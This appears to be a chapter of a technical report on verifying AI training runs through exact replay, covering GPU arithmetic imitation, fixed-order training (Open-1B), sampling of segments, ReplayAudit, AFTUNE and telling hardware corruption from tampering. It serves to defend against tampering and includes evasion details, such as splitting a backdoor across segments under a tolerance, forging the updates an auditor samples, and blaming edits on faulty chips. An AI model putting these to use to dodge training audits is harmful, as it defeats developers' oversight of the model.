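If the auditor knew exactly how the trainer's GPU rounds, a program could imitate it and the trainer would not need to log anything. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, the parts of the GPU that do most of the multiplication in modern training. NVIDIA does not fully document their arithmetic, so the researchers worked it out by running carefully chosen numbers through the cores. For example, to find how many digits the hardware keeps, they added 1, −1 and a small number, then made the small number smaller until it disappeared from the result.

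Each Tensor Core operation adds 16 products to a running total. Ampere chips such as the A100 add the first eight products to the total, then the other eight. Hopper chips such as the H100 add all 16 at once and keep 25 binary digits during the sum, one more than Ampere. Both cut off any extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues wrote programs that imitate these steps on an ordinary CPU. They studied Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace chips and the FP16, BF16 and FP8 formats. In 100,000 multiplications of random 16 × 16 matrices, the programs' results matched the GPU's in every bit. They also report complete success with 4,096 × 4,096 matrices.

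One of their examples is puzzling. They report that a short sum gives 0 on a Lovelace chip and 0.0020 on an A100, but they also find that Lovelace and Ampere chips add numbers in the same way, so the A100, which is an Ampere chip, should also return 0. The two measurements may have used different software. If so, knowing the chip is not enough to reproduce a result exactly.

A full training replay would require several more pieces:

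- The auditor would need to know how NVIDIA's libraries split large matrices into small blocks and in what order they combine the results. The random tests used specially written GPU programs instead of those libraries.
- Attention and convolution need further reverse engineering. Other researchers have already written exact CPU versions of NVIDIA's basic functions, such as exponentials.
- The program would have to reproduce the way the cluster averages gradients across GPUs.
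- The trainer would still have to use deterministic settings, because no imitation can recover the order of atomic additions after the run.

Speed is another obstacle. On an Apple M4 Pro CPU, one multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds. A single training step of the 1.6-billion-weight model described below involves as much arithmetic as about 280,000 of these multiplications, by the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token, and would take the CPU about five months. Badash and colleagues suggest that a GPU version could be faster. In the meantime, an auditor could use the method to check individual multiplications from a disputed step.

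### Fixing the order of arithmetic during training

The trainer can instead use software that adds numbers in the same order on every machine. Arun and colleagues at Gensyn wrote a library, RepOps, that does this. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum of products. RepOps computes many entries at once, in any order, but adds the products within each entry one at a time in a fixed order. It also includes its own versions of functions such as exponentials, because machines may otherwise calculate them differently.

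The first version supported only FP32 and a single GPU. Multiplying large matrices took about 35% longer than with NVIDIA's routines on a T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. The introduction to *Verde* gives a figure under 30%, which these measurements don't support. Multiplying small matrices took about three times as long as with NVIDIA's routines because small matrices leave more of the GPU idle. The table shows the extra time for complete training tasks.

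| Task in FP32 | T4 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | 258% | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning small adapters for Llama (8 billion weights) | not tested | 126% |

Arun and colleagues argue that their method is better than a rounding log because it needs no log and works in lower-precision formats. When they wrote, their software did not yet support formats below FP32, so the second advantage was still only a prospect. Their company has since trained a model in lower precision.

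### Open-1B

That model is Open-1B, the 1.61-billion-weight language model mentioned at the start of the report. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs for about four weeks. They designed the run so that anyone could replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and get the same bits. This required them to fix three things.

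**Arithmetic.** An updated version of RepOps adds numbers in the same order everywhere and never uses fused multiply-add. It replaces subnormal numbers with zero on all hardware because Apple's GPUs already do. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so splitting the work differently doesn't change it. CPUs divide directly, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so Donaghy and colleagues made every machine multiply by the same reciprocal.

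**Data order.** The seed and the list of data files determine a single sequence of text windows. The software defines this sequence before dividing it among the GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes a window but not which windows belong to a step.

**Communication.** Donaghy and colleagues replaced NVIDIA's standard routines for adding gradients across GPUs with ones that use a fixed order within each machine and fixed pairs between machines.

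To audit a step, the auditor

1. loads the model and optimiser as they were before the step, and rebuilds the batch from the seed and data files;
2. computes the gradients that each of the 48 GPUs computed, one GPU at a time;
3. adds them in the order that the cluster used;
4. updates the weights and hashes the result;
5. compares the hash with the one published for that step.

The published hash covers the data, weights, gradients and optimiser state, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the trainer's weights from the end of the step. Engineering problems forced Donaghy and colleagues to restart training from earlier checkpoints several times, and they used the hashes to confirm that the repeated steps matched. Those repeats ran on the training cluster, so they are some evidence that steps can be repeated exactly there, but not that other hardware would produce the same results.

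Donaghy and colleagues do not report how long an audit takes. A typical step took 28 seconds on the cluster, including about 6 seconds for hashing, so one H100 would probably need 15 to 20 minutes to replay it. Replaying the whole run on one H100 would take about three years, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. The released checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so a volunteer checking a step between two checkpoints would first have to replay the steps since the earlier one.

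### What exact replay cost Open-1B

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an optimised PyTorch version of the same model. The table gives training speeds in thousands of tokens per second.

| Machines (eight H100s each) | PyTorch, BF16 | Reproducible, BF16 | Reproducible, int8 | PyTorch's advantage over int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 23.6 | 42.1 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534 | 46.8 | 82.7 | 6.5 times |
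| 4 | 923 | 91.8 | 159.7 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136 | 129.1 | 217.5 | 5.2 times |

Donaghy and colleagues put the slowdown at about fivefold, but that figure leaves out the hashes that an audit needs. With a hash at every step, the speed on six machines falls to 169,400 tokens per second, which makes PyTorch 6.7 times faster. They expect to remove most of the slowdown from hashing by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

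The gap between PyTorch and the reproducible software narrows with more machines mainly because PyTorch slows down. The cluster had a slow network, and PyTorch, being faster, spends a larger share of its time waiting for it. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to the single-machine figure of 6.8.

Finally, the two versions use different number formats. In BF16, reproducible training was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine and 8.8 times slower on six. Open-1B used int8, a format for whole numbers from −128 to 127, for most of its multiplication. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result, and the software can use fast Tensor Cores and still match other hardware. In BF16, the order inside a Tensor Core does affect the result, as Badash and colleagues found. This probably explains why reproducible BF16 is so slow,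 and why its overhead is much larger than the 67% that Arun and colleagues measured for a Llama model of similar size in FP32.

Using int8 also made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss was about 0.2 higher than the PyTorch BF16 version's, so it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (geometric mean). Most of this gap probably comes from the coarser number format. A fixed order of addition produces different rounding errors, but there is no reason to expect them to be more harmful. Donaghy and colleagues did not train a full reproducible BF16 model, which would have separated the two effects.

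The slowdown also limited how much text the researchers could train Open-1B on. The model averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9.

### Choosing between the routes

The table compares the routes for a trainer who has already agreed on the data, seed and settings with the auditor.

| Route | Extra cost for the trainer | Hardware the auditor can use | Choice left to the trainer |
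|---|---|---|---|
| Same hardware, deterministic settings | 1.6% to 8.2% in one test; probably more with tensor parallelism | The same GPU model and usually the same layout | None |
| Rounding log | 17% to 38% in a prototype, possibly excluding FP64, plus a very large log | Three NVIDIA GPU types so far | A few dozen roundings per step, if the auditor checks the log |
| Imitating the GPU | Only the cost of deterministic settings | Any CPU, but very slowly and only for matrix multiplication so far | None |
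| Fixed order of arithmetic | 67% to 374% for FP32 training on one GPU; five to seven times the training time for Open-1B | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, and most CPUs | None |

For an organisation worried about its own insiders, replaying on the same hardware looks like the best option. It already owns the right GPUs, and a slowdown of a few per cent is much easier to justify than a fivefold one. An outside auditor may not have access to the same hardware. Fixed-order training solves that problem and leaves the trainer no room to manipulate a log, but few companies would accept a fivefold slowdown for a frontier model. It may be more practical for short but sensitive stages, such as the final fine-tuning.

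Combining the two approaches could work better than either alone. Open-1B's data order and communication routines don't depend on its slow arithmetic, so a trainer could keep them and use NVIDIA's fast deterministic routines for the rest. An auditor with one H100 could then imitate a whole cluster of H100s, as long as each piece of the batch kept its original size so that NVIDIA's software chose the same kernels. The auditor would still need the same type of GPU as the trainer. Tensor parallelism would need an equivalent fixed order, and a single GPU might not have enough memory for the largest models.

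### Cryptographic proofs of training

A trainer could also give the auditor a cryptographic proof, a short file showing that the declared computation produced the result, which the auditor can check without repeating the training or seeing the weights. This would suit a company that wants to keep its model secret, but producing a proof currently takes far too much computation. Arun and colleagues estimate that it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation being proved. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a classifier with 10 million weights. Their own method took 6 seconds for a comparable step.

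Newer systems can handle larger models, but only for limited tasks. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one system takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of training small adapters for a 13-billion-weight model. Existing systems also approximate floating-point numbers with whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design that would check the real BF16 calculation. The trainer would publish hashes of intermediate results during training, then prove only the small parts that the auditor picks at random. They estimate this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because of deterministic settings, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design has 13 unsolved problems, including how to prove the gradient calculation for even a million weights.

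Random sampling would also be weak against small edits. The design checks 4,605 entries of a result, which is almost certain to expose tampering that affects 1% of the result's entries. If an insider changed one weight in 100,000, as some sparse backdoors do, checking 4,605 of the updated weights would have about a 4.5% chance of including an altered one. An exact replay of the step would expose the edit every time.

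## Choosing which segments to replay and investigating a mismatch

Replaying every segment takes about as much computation as the original training, so most auditors will replay only a sample. The sample can miss an altered segment, and replaying an altered segment reveals the change only if the results differ by more than the tolerance. When a replay does not match, the auditor has to work out whether the cause was rounding, a wrong setting, a faulty chip or deliberate tampering.

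### What a random sample can show

Suppose a run has N segments, an insider has altered s of them, and the auditor replays m segments chosen at random. The chance of missing every altered segment is approximately

(1 − s/N)^m

With N = 1,000 and m = 100, the formula gives:

| Altered segments | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 30 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

An auditor who never picks the same segment twice does slightly better, with a 35% rather than 37% chance of missing all ten altered segments. If all 100 replays match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the 1,000 segments contain a detectable change. That is useful against a trainer who skipped much of the work, but weak against an insider, who may need to edit only one checkpoint. A 95% chance of catching a single edit requires replaying 95% of the segments.

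A tolerance also makes sampling more likely to miss tampering. If q is the chance that replaying an altered segment exposes the change, the chance that no replay exposes a change is (1 − qs/N)^m. Exact replay makes q equal to 1, but q falls to zero for changes that stay well inside a tolerance.

The smallest ResNet-34 backdoor described earlier had a size of 0.88. If the tolerance were 0.05 per segment, an attacker could divide the backdoor among 18 segments and pass even if the auditor replayed all 1,000, as long as replay error was small and later training did not undo the change. A tighter tolerance would help against this gradual edit, but more replays would not. If the attacker inserted the whole backdoor in one segment, a sample of 100 segments would probably miss it. Replaying more segments would improve the chance of catching it, but tightening the tolerance would not, because the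 edit would already be far over the limit.

Poisoned data gives a similar result. In the earlier example of 250 undeclared documents spread over 130,000 steps, about 227 of the 1,300 hundred-step segments would contain at least one. A random sample of 100 segments would include about 17 of these, and would almost never miss them all. But the auditor would learn nothing if one document's effect were smaller than the replay error.

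### Deciding where to look

The auditor can make some segments more likely to be replayed than others. Late edits are the most likely to survive, so in a run of 1,000 segments, an auditor with 100 replays could check the last 50 segments and 50 random ones from the other 950. This catches any detectable edit in the last 50 segments, but it lowers the chance of catching a single edit elsewhere to about 5%, from 10% if all 100 were chosen at random. Segments with unusually wide tolerances are also worth checking more often.

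Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the largest updates in each epoch, because they expected false records to contain large jumps. Fang and colleagues showed that this does not guarantee catching a forgery. Their forger knew that the auditor would replay the five largest updates per epoch and made sure that those five were valid. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the auditor never selected an invalid update. Replaying only some updates would be safe only if the selection always included an invalid update whenever the run contained one, and nobody knows how to select updates that way.

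An insider's edit could escape this rule without planning. Adding a change that is at right angles to the honest update and one-tenth as long lengthens the update by only 0.5%, so it hardly affects which updates are largest.

### Fixing the record before the draw

The auditor must keep the selection of segments unpredictable until the trainer can no longer change the record. An insider who knew the selection in advance could tamper only with the other segments. An insider who learned it later but could still replace checkpoints could swap in untampered ones for the selected segments. The trainer should therefore give the auditor hashes of every checkpoint, the data and the settings before the auditor draws the sample, so that nobody can replace a checkpoint unnoticed.

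*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) proposes choosing which segments to replay using a public random number released after the trainer has sealed the record. The auditor combines this number with a hash of the record, so neither side can influence the choice. The trainer must not be able to submit several records and keep the one that gives the most convenient selection. The prototype used locally generated random numbers instead of a public source.

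Auditing during training is riskier than auditing afterward. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, point out that a dishonest trainer could watch when and where checks happen and move the tampering to places that seem less likely to be checked. They prefer to wait until training ends, but for a run that lasts months, that could mean discovering an early edit only after spending the whole budget. It seems a reasonable compromise to collect hashes as the trainer saves each checkpoint and to draw segments uniformly from the completed part of the run.

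### Using training records to guide the sample

Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit to find altered steps with fewer replays. It is for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a language model with small adapters. At every step, the trainer commits to the loss, the size of the weight update and a hash of the full training state. It also saves complete checkpoints at regular intervals. After the trainer seals the record, the auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their update size and change in loss are. The auditor then picks about 80% of the steps to check at random from the most unusual 15%, and the rest at random from the whole run.

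Because a dishonest trainer could invent the records, the auditor uses them only to choose which steps to check. To check a step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, replays up to that step and compares the results exactly. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the trainer reported an update of size zero for one step. The auditor's replay gave 0.085, so the run failed the audit. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

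Whether the ranking helps depends on the kind of tampering. The table shows how many checks Xia and colleagues needed for a 90% chance of selecting at least one altered step out of 100, using a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Tampering | Uniform random checks | Guided checks | Effect of guidance on audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 49% shorter |
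| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 67% shorter |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 38% longer |

They chose these numbers of checks knowing which steps they had altered. A real auditor would not know this, so the savings are the best an auditor could hope for in these cases.

Favoring steps with unusual losses or updates could make a small, deliberate edit harder to find, because such an edit need not affect the loss or make the update noticeably larger. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, uniform sampling has a 5% chance of selecting any particular step. Under ReplayAudit's rule, that chance falls to about 1% for a step outside the most unusual 15%. An auditor worried about insiders should choose most of the steps uniformly at random.

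ReplayAudit needs the same type of hardware and software that the trainer used. Across models of 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched exactly. Training the 7-billion-weight model took 13% to 50% longer, and the slowdown was larger for longer texts. Nearly all of the slowdown came from deterministic routines, and keeping the records added less than 1%.

### Checking blocks of layers without revealing the weights

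Jin and colleagues designed their system, AFTUNE, for customers who are not allowed to see the model's weights. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The trainer saves and hashes the values that pass between blocks, along with the weights and optimiser state at the start and end of each block. A protected area of a processor on the trainer's premises recalculates the blocks the customer selects and reports only whether they match.

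Each block is small enough to fit in the protected area's memory, but dividing the run by layer as well as by step gives an insider more places to hide an edit. The table shows some of the detection rates that Jin and colleagues calculated for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, with each block covering four layers and eight steps.

| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
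| Skipping 25% of steps | 5% of all blocks | 87% |
| Poisoning 10% of examples | 20% of all blocks | 36% |
| Poisoning 10% of examples | 10% of the blocks that receive the data | 98% |
| Changing 10% of the weights in one step | 50% of all blocks | 50% |

The last row is the most relevant to a direct edit. When the edit touches only one block, the auditor's chance of selecting that block equals the share of blocks checked.

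AFTUNE lengthened training by 18% to 36% for this model and by 11% to 28% for a 14-billion-weight model. It stored 131 to 304 GB for every 2,048 examples, so even a fine-tuning run on 200,000 examples would need at least 13 TB. Checking one block took 21 to 122 seconds, and several protected processors can check different blocks at once.

AFTUNE accepts small numerical differences, so the size of its tolerance matters. The earlier comparisons of backdoor size with replay error had to combine separate studies, but Jin and colleagues measured both on the same models, which provides some direct evidence. In BF16, a successful backdoor required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than the error from recalculating a block. This is encouraging for an auditor who checks every block, but Jin and colleagues tested whole backdoors, not ones divided into many pieces that would each pass.

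### What to do after a mismatch

The auditor should first copy the disputed checkpoints and logs to storage that the trainer's staff cannot change. The investigation can then proceed in four stages.

1. **Repeat the replay.** The auditor runs the segment again on the same machine and on another of the same type. If deterministic replays disagree with each other, the auditor's own equipment or software is at fault.
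2. **Try the trainer's hardware.** The auditor replays the segment on the original machines and on a healthy machine of the same type. Using only the original machines could mislead, because a permanently faulty chip might make the same error again.
3. **Compare layers.** The auditor checks each layer's difference against those from honest replays. Over many steps, a change in one layer spreads to the others through the gradients, so this works best on short segments.
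4. **Narrow the dispute to one step.** The auditor can then examine the exact batch, settings and machines involved.

If replays are exact, the last stage can be made fast with a hash tree, which condenses many checkpoints into a single hash. Suppose the trainer saved eight checkpoints, C₁ to C₈. The trainer hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes those two together to get one, called the root. Changing any bit of any checkpoint changes the root.

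The auditor replays the run without a break and builds a second tree. If the roots differ, the two sides compare smaller parts of their trees:

- The hashes covering C₁ to C₄ match, so the first difference must be in C₅ to C₈.
- The hashes covering C₅ and C₆ differ.
- The hashes of C₅ match, so C₆ is the first checkpoint that differs.

The dispute is now about the training between C₅ and C₆. This binary search took three comparisons, and a run with 1,024 checkpoints would need ten. Srivastava and colleagues use it so that a judge with little computing power can settle a dispute by repeating only the disputed segment. The search also stops an auditor from accusing a trainer without showing where the two runs diverged.

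Saving every step of a large model would take too much storage, so Arun and colleagues search for the first mismatch in rounds. The trainer saves, say, 20 checkpoints during the run. In a dispute, both sides rerun only the interval that contains the first mismatch, save 20 checkpoints within it and repeat until they reach a single step. They rerun less than 6% of the training, or about 1% with 100 checkpoints per round. A second search finds the first operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication, where the two sides disagree. The referee may then have to recalculate only that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The method requires exact replay and at least one honest party. Open-1B publishes a hash for every step, so its volunteer auditors can skip the first search.

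With approximate replay, rounding changes the first hash, so the search fails. The auditor has to compare distances instead, starting with the trainer's weights halfway through the segment. About seven rounds are enough to narrow 100 steps to one. If the trainer didn't save those weights, it has to regenerate them by rerunning the segment. If an insider added an undeclared change v to honest weights H, an honest rerun on the same deterministic setup ends at H rather than at the committed H + v. The trainer then has no valid series of steps that leads to the checkpoint.

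### How often hardware corrupts training

A mismatch that remains after these checks may not be sabotage. Chips sometimes return wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that during a run on several groups of 8,960 chips each, the system repeated about 0.25% of steps because their measurements looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about 15 in every 100,000 steps. Google's software compares checksums from each chip and usually finds the faulty one within minutes. The rate excludes corruption that didn't make any measurement look suspicious, which is the kind most likely to remain in the final weights.

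Meta has found such faults harder to trace. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report 678 unexpected interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. They attribute 37 of these to numerical problems or silent corruption, which they traced to seven machines in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. A difference concentrated in a few weights therefore does not prove a deliberate edit, although an edit that large would be hard to hide.

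*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones. The healthy machines agreed exactly, so every difference came from a fault. The largest error in a single step's gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's length, but on one machine it was only about 10⁻¹⁵. Errors from faulty hardware can therefore be much larger than rounding errors or too small to notice. During pretraining, the loss looked almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors that affected the weights until step 450.

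Studies that simulate faults suggest where corruption matters most. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that faults in attention's query and key calculations caused lasting deviations when they occurred while the model was making predictions. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that only a minority of the bit errors caused by GPU faults are single flipped bits, so an auditor cannot identify corruption just by looking for one changed bit.

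### Telling the causes apart

The table shows what an auditor would expect to find for each cause.

| Cause | Replay on a healthy machine of the trainer's type | Pattern | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replay error | Matches exactly, if the original run was deterministic | Resembles differences between honest replays | The distance is usually only slightly above the tolerance |
| Wrong configuration | Does not match | Returns in every segment that used the wrong setting | Correcting the setting removes the mismatch |
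| Silent hardware corruption | Does not match | Often limited to certain steps and one machine's share of the work | The suspect machine makes errors in other tests |
| Deliberate change | Does not match | Appears wherever the insider made the change | Access logs, an unexplained restart or a change in the model's behaviour |

Ordinary replay error and honest configuration mistakes are usually easy to confirm, because the auditor can make the mismatch disappear. A wrong setting could still be deliberate, so the auditor should find out who changed it and whether anyone approved the change.

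Hardware corruption and tampering are harder to separate, since healthy machines disagree with the trainer's checkpoint in both cases. The best evidence of a hardware fault is a repeat failure on the suspect machine. Salpekar and colleagues run the same deterministic training on many machines and look for any whose checkpoints differ. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes similar tests on single machines and replays meant to reproduce faults across several machines.

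The optimiser's running averages could provide another clue. A corrupted gradient changes both the weights and these averages, but editing only the saved weights leaves the averages unchanged. The clue is suggestive at best, because a fault during the weight update can also change the weights alone, and a careful insider could edit both. The job's history may be more useful, because editing a saved checkpoint affects the run only if training restarts from that file. An unexplained restart soon after the disputed step would therefore be suspicious.

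The auditor can also test the model with and without the leftover difference. If adding it makes the model favour a particular company, random corruption is a very unlikely explanation. Finding no change in behaviour is only weak evidence against tampering, because the auditor may not know a backdoor's trigger.

The auditor may have no way to tell corruption from tampering if the leftover difference is small, has no visible effect and comes from a machine that now works. Ma and colleagues found that one machine rarely made errors when they compared results after every part of a layer, but produced wrong gradients at every step when they compared only once per step. They suspect that the closer monitoring slowed the machine enough to suppress the fault. A faulty machine can therefore pass its tests, and it may already have been repaired or replaced. An insider could exploit this by blaming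 tampering on a machine with a history of errors.

The auditor can still repair the model without knowing the cause. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that recalculating the latest step immediately after detecting a harmful fault effectively limited the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. If the auditor found the mismatch later, the trainer would have to return to the last verified checkpoint and repeat everything since. The auditor should record the event as unexplained instead of assuming a hardware fault, because several unexplained mismatches that push the weights in the same direction would be much more suspicious than one.

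### Matching the released model to the audited one

An insider could leave the training run untouched and replace the weights just before release. The auditor should therefore hash the released file and compare the result with the hash of the last audited checkpoint. Xia and colleagues include the final weights' hash in the sealed record for this purpose.

The released file often differs from the audited checkpoint for legitimate reasons. Developers may convert FP32 weights to a smaller format, merge adapters into the main model or average several checkpoints, and each of these changes the hash. The auditor should repeat these steps from the audited checkpoint with reviewed code, then compare the result with the released file bit for bit. Any fine-tuning after the audited checkpoint is further training and needs its own replay.

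Customers who use a model over the internet never see its weights file. AFTUNE lets them check individual answers by having the protected processor recalculate selected layers with weights whose hashes match the audited ones. This check could also reveal a tampered chip that substitutes weights while the model runs. Jin and colleagues recommend at least FP32 for these checks because, in BF16, changes to the model's internal values that were large enough to alter an answer were often no larger than ordinary numerical error.
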